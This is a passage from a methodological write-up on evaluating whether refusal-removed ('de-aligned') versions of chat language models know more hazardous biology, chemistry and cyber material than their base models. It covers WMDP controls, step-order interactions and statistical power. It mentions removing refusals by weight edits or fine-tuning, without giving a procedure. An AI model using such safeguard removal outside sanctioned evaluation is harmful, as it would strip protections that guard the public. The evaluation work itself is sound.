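The choice of checkpoint also determines how much refusal there is to remove. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% for Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, but preference training raised it to 3.9% in the final Instruct model. The rate for the final Think model was 7.6%.

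The base model did not give an unsafe answer more than half of the time, perhaps because it refused or wrote something irrelevant. A test with written answers should therefore count refusals, irrelevant replies and wrong answers separately for every version. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

A fair comparison needs at least three de-aligned versions of the chat model, because an evaluator who tests only one can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from removing refusals or from the particular method used. One version should come from a direct edit and two from fine-tuning on different data. If the developer has a helpful-only model, that should be a fourth.

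Every combination should get the same number of candidate prompts, and the final prompt should be chosen on held-out questions. The search should also vary the number of solved examples, because more is not always better. In Munjal and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics, eight solved examples raised the scores of four base models and lowered those of the other four. Chat-format prompts should be allowed solved examples too, or the base model will again have an advantage that comes from the prompt.

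The harmless control shows whether a gap is specific to hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues used two parts of MMLU in this way. One leaves out the biology subjects altogether, and the other consists of high-school and college biology, without virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP. The quantity to report is

(D − B on WMDP) − (D − B on the control)

If a de-aligned model leads its base model by 3 points on both WMDP and the control set, the lead probably comes from general test-taking skill or better reasoning. A lead of 3 points on WMDP and none on the control set would suggest that the cause is specific to the hazardous questions.

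The two sets need to be about equally hard, because a model that scores 90% has less room to improve than one that scores 60%. The evaluator can match them using a model from another family, but shouldn't use the base model under test. Some questions that the base model got right by luck would count as easy, and its score on them would fall on a retest.

A model that doesn't know the subject makes a useful second control. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents to see whether unfamiliarity with the format was holding down their scores. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the robust WMDP questions, and a model whose pretraining text had been filtered to remove hazardous biology gained 2.0, so the gains almost certainly came from practice with the format. Without the filtered model for comparison, the unfiltered model's WMDP gain and 2.1-point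 drop on MMLU would have suggested that the training had taught it some hazardous biology.

WMDP mostly tests recall, so the full test also needs questions that reward reasoning, with the same limit on reasoning length for every version. Tool use is harder to include but possible. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran base models on software repair, command-line tasks and web research, with the same set-up for every model and eight attempts per task. All of them completed some tasks. This weakens the claim that base models can't use tools without post-training, but the paper compares base models only with one another, so it doesn't show how far they trail their chat versions. Strong models tended to do well across set-ups, but the exact ranking changed with the surrounding software, so a comparison of base and de-aligned models would need more than one set-up.

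### When the order of the steps matters

The three-part identity splits D − B into the effects of changing the weights, then changing the format, and then removing the refusals. Making these changes in another order can give different parts with the same total. Showing this with the invented scores used earlier requires two combinations that the identity leaves out: G, the base model in chat format, and E, the de-aligned model with the few-shot completion prompt.

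| Version | Completion prompt | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | B = 64 | G = 40 |
| Chat model | F = 62 | C = 66 |
| De-aligned | E = 63 | D = 65 |

There are three ways to get from B to D, because nobody can remove refusals before post-training has added them:

| Order of the steps | Weights | Format | Removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, format, removal | F − B = −2 | C − F = +4 | D − C = −1 | +1 |
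| Weights, removal, format | F − B = −2 | D − E = +2 | E − F = +1 | +1 |
| Format, weights, removal | C − G = +26 | G − B = −24 | D − C = −1 | +1 |

The measured effect of post-training depends on the prompt format. With a completion prompt, the chat model scores 2 points lower than the base model. In chat format, it scores 26 points higher, because the base model can't handle the chat template.

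The difference between the two weights effects is

(C − G) − (F − B) = C − G − F + B

which is 28 points here. The two format effects, C − F and G − B, differ by the same amount, since (C − F) − (G − B) is the same sum in another order. Statisticians call this quantity the interaction. If it is zero, the format changes both models' scores equally and the order doesn't matter. A study that leaves out G can't calculate it and has no way to know whether its weights effect depends on the prompt.

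In Lee and colleagues' tests on harmless questions without solved examples, the effect of post-training differed between the letter and cloze formats by 61.4 points for Mistral Small on HellaSwag, but by only 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

Fine-tuning tends to raise a base model's score a lot when the model hasn't learned the answer format. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested its pretrained models on questions that list each option with its letter, and they got 23% right. After one pass through 122,000 examples in that format, they got 66% right on similar questions they hadn't seen. The tuning may have improved their reading a little, but most of the 43-point gain probably came from learning how to give an answer. The same tuning would presumably have added much less with a format the models already knew.

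WMDP's lettered questions resemble MMLU's, so the effect of changing weights on WMDP scores probably depends little on whether the test uses letters or cloze. OLMo 2 7B offers a partial check. Its score changes on the lettered and cloze versions differ by about 3.4 points, but the two versions don't contain the same questions, and both changes are close to chance error. The interaction between weights and the chat template could be much larger, and nobody seems to have measured it on WMDP.

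Averaging over the possible orders would give one number for each effect, but the average would depend heavily on G, a combination nobody would use in practice. Reporting every cell of the table is more informative. To answer the practical question, an evaluator can compare the base model and the de-aligned model, each in its best format, with both formats chosen on held-out questions. The interaction explains where the gap between the two models comes from.

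### Which differences the test can detect

A score from a limited number of questions contains chance error, because another set of equally good questions would give a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,273) = 1.3 points on the biology questions and 2.3 points on the 408 chemistry questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it is ±2.5 points for biology and ±4.4 for chemistry. For a model that scored 78.1% on the biology questions, the formula gives ±2.3 points, which matches the interval in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

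If the evaluator treats two models' scores as unrelated, the errors combine and the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points in biology. But both models answer the same questions, and a question that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better. Only the questions on which they differ count. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and the gap is small, then

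standard error of the gap ≈ √(d / n)

For d = 10% of the biology questions, this is √(0.1 / 1,273) = 0.9 points, half the figure for unrelated scores.

At 10% disagreement, one model is right and the other wrong on 127 biology questions. If each is right on about half of these, their scores are about equal. If the split is 76 to 51, the gap is 25 questions, or 2 points, and equally good models would show a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. If the split is 70 to 57, the gap is 1 point, and equally good models would show one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

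The last two columns of the next table show how large a true gap must be for a study to detect it four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold. This minimum is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

| WMDP questions | Number | Standard error of one score at 70% | Standard error of the gap, 10% disagreement | Detectable gap, 10% disagreement | Detectable gap, 20% disagreement |
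|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| All three | 3,668 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

WMDP biology can therefore detect a 3-point gap if the two models rarely disagree, and a 5-point gap in almost any case. It can't reliably detect a 1-point gap, which would take about 7,800 questions at 10% disagreement, more than twice the number in all of WMDP. Most gaps between base and chat models are too small for the chemistry questions to detect.

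By these figures, Gemma's gain of 2.8 points on the lettered biology questions is statistically significant if its two versions disagreed on fewer than about 26% of the questions. OLMo's gain of 2.4 points on the cloze version is significant if its two versions disagreed on fewer than about 16%. O'Brien and colleagues' table gives only total scores, so readers can't check how often the versions disagreed. With almost no extra effort, evaluators could publish which questions each model got right.

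Finding no significant gap doesn't show that two models are equal. Suppose the measured gap in biology is 0.2 points and the models disagree on 10% of questions. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.9, so the evaluator can rule out a gap of 2 points in either direction. With the same result in chemistry, the interval would be about ±3 points, so the evaluator could rule out only larger gaps.

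The interaction and the comparison with a control are harder to measure, because each combines four scores instead of two. If the two gaps vary independently, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, to about 1.3 points in biology at 10% disagreement. A study could then detect an interaction, or a gap specific to hazardous questions, only if it were about 3.5 points or larger.

A larger test doesn't remove every source of error. The RedSage test has about 30,000 questions, so a single score has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points. Sampling error can't explain gaps of 2 points on that test, but a difference in scoring rules can. Refusals are another source of error. The Code World Model team found that gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven, and how the evaluator counts those refusals could move the score by more than the standard error of a gap.

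Fine-tuning adds its own error, because runs of the same procedure with different random choices produce models with different scores. If scores had a hypothetical standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the average of three runs would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than the 0.9 points that come from the biology questions. Reducing this error would take more runs rather than more questions.

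Small losses of rare knowledge could also go undetected. If post-training erased the facts behind ten of the biology questions, the score would fall by 0.8 points, less than one standard error of the gap. To detect such a loss, an evaluator would need to have both models write answers to a separate set of questions about obscure but harmless facts, with several questions on each fact.
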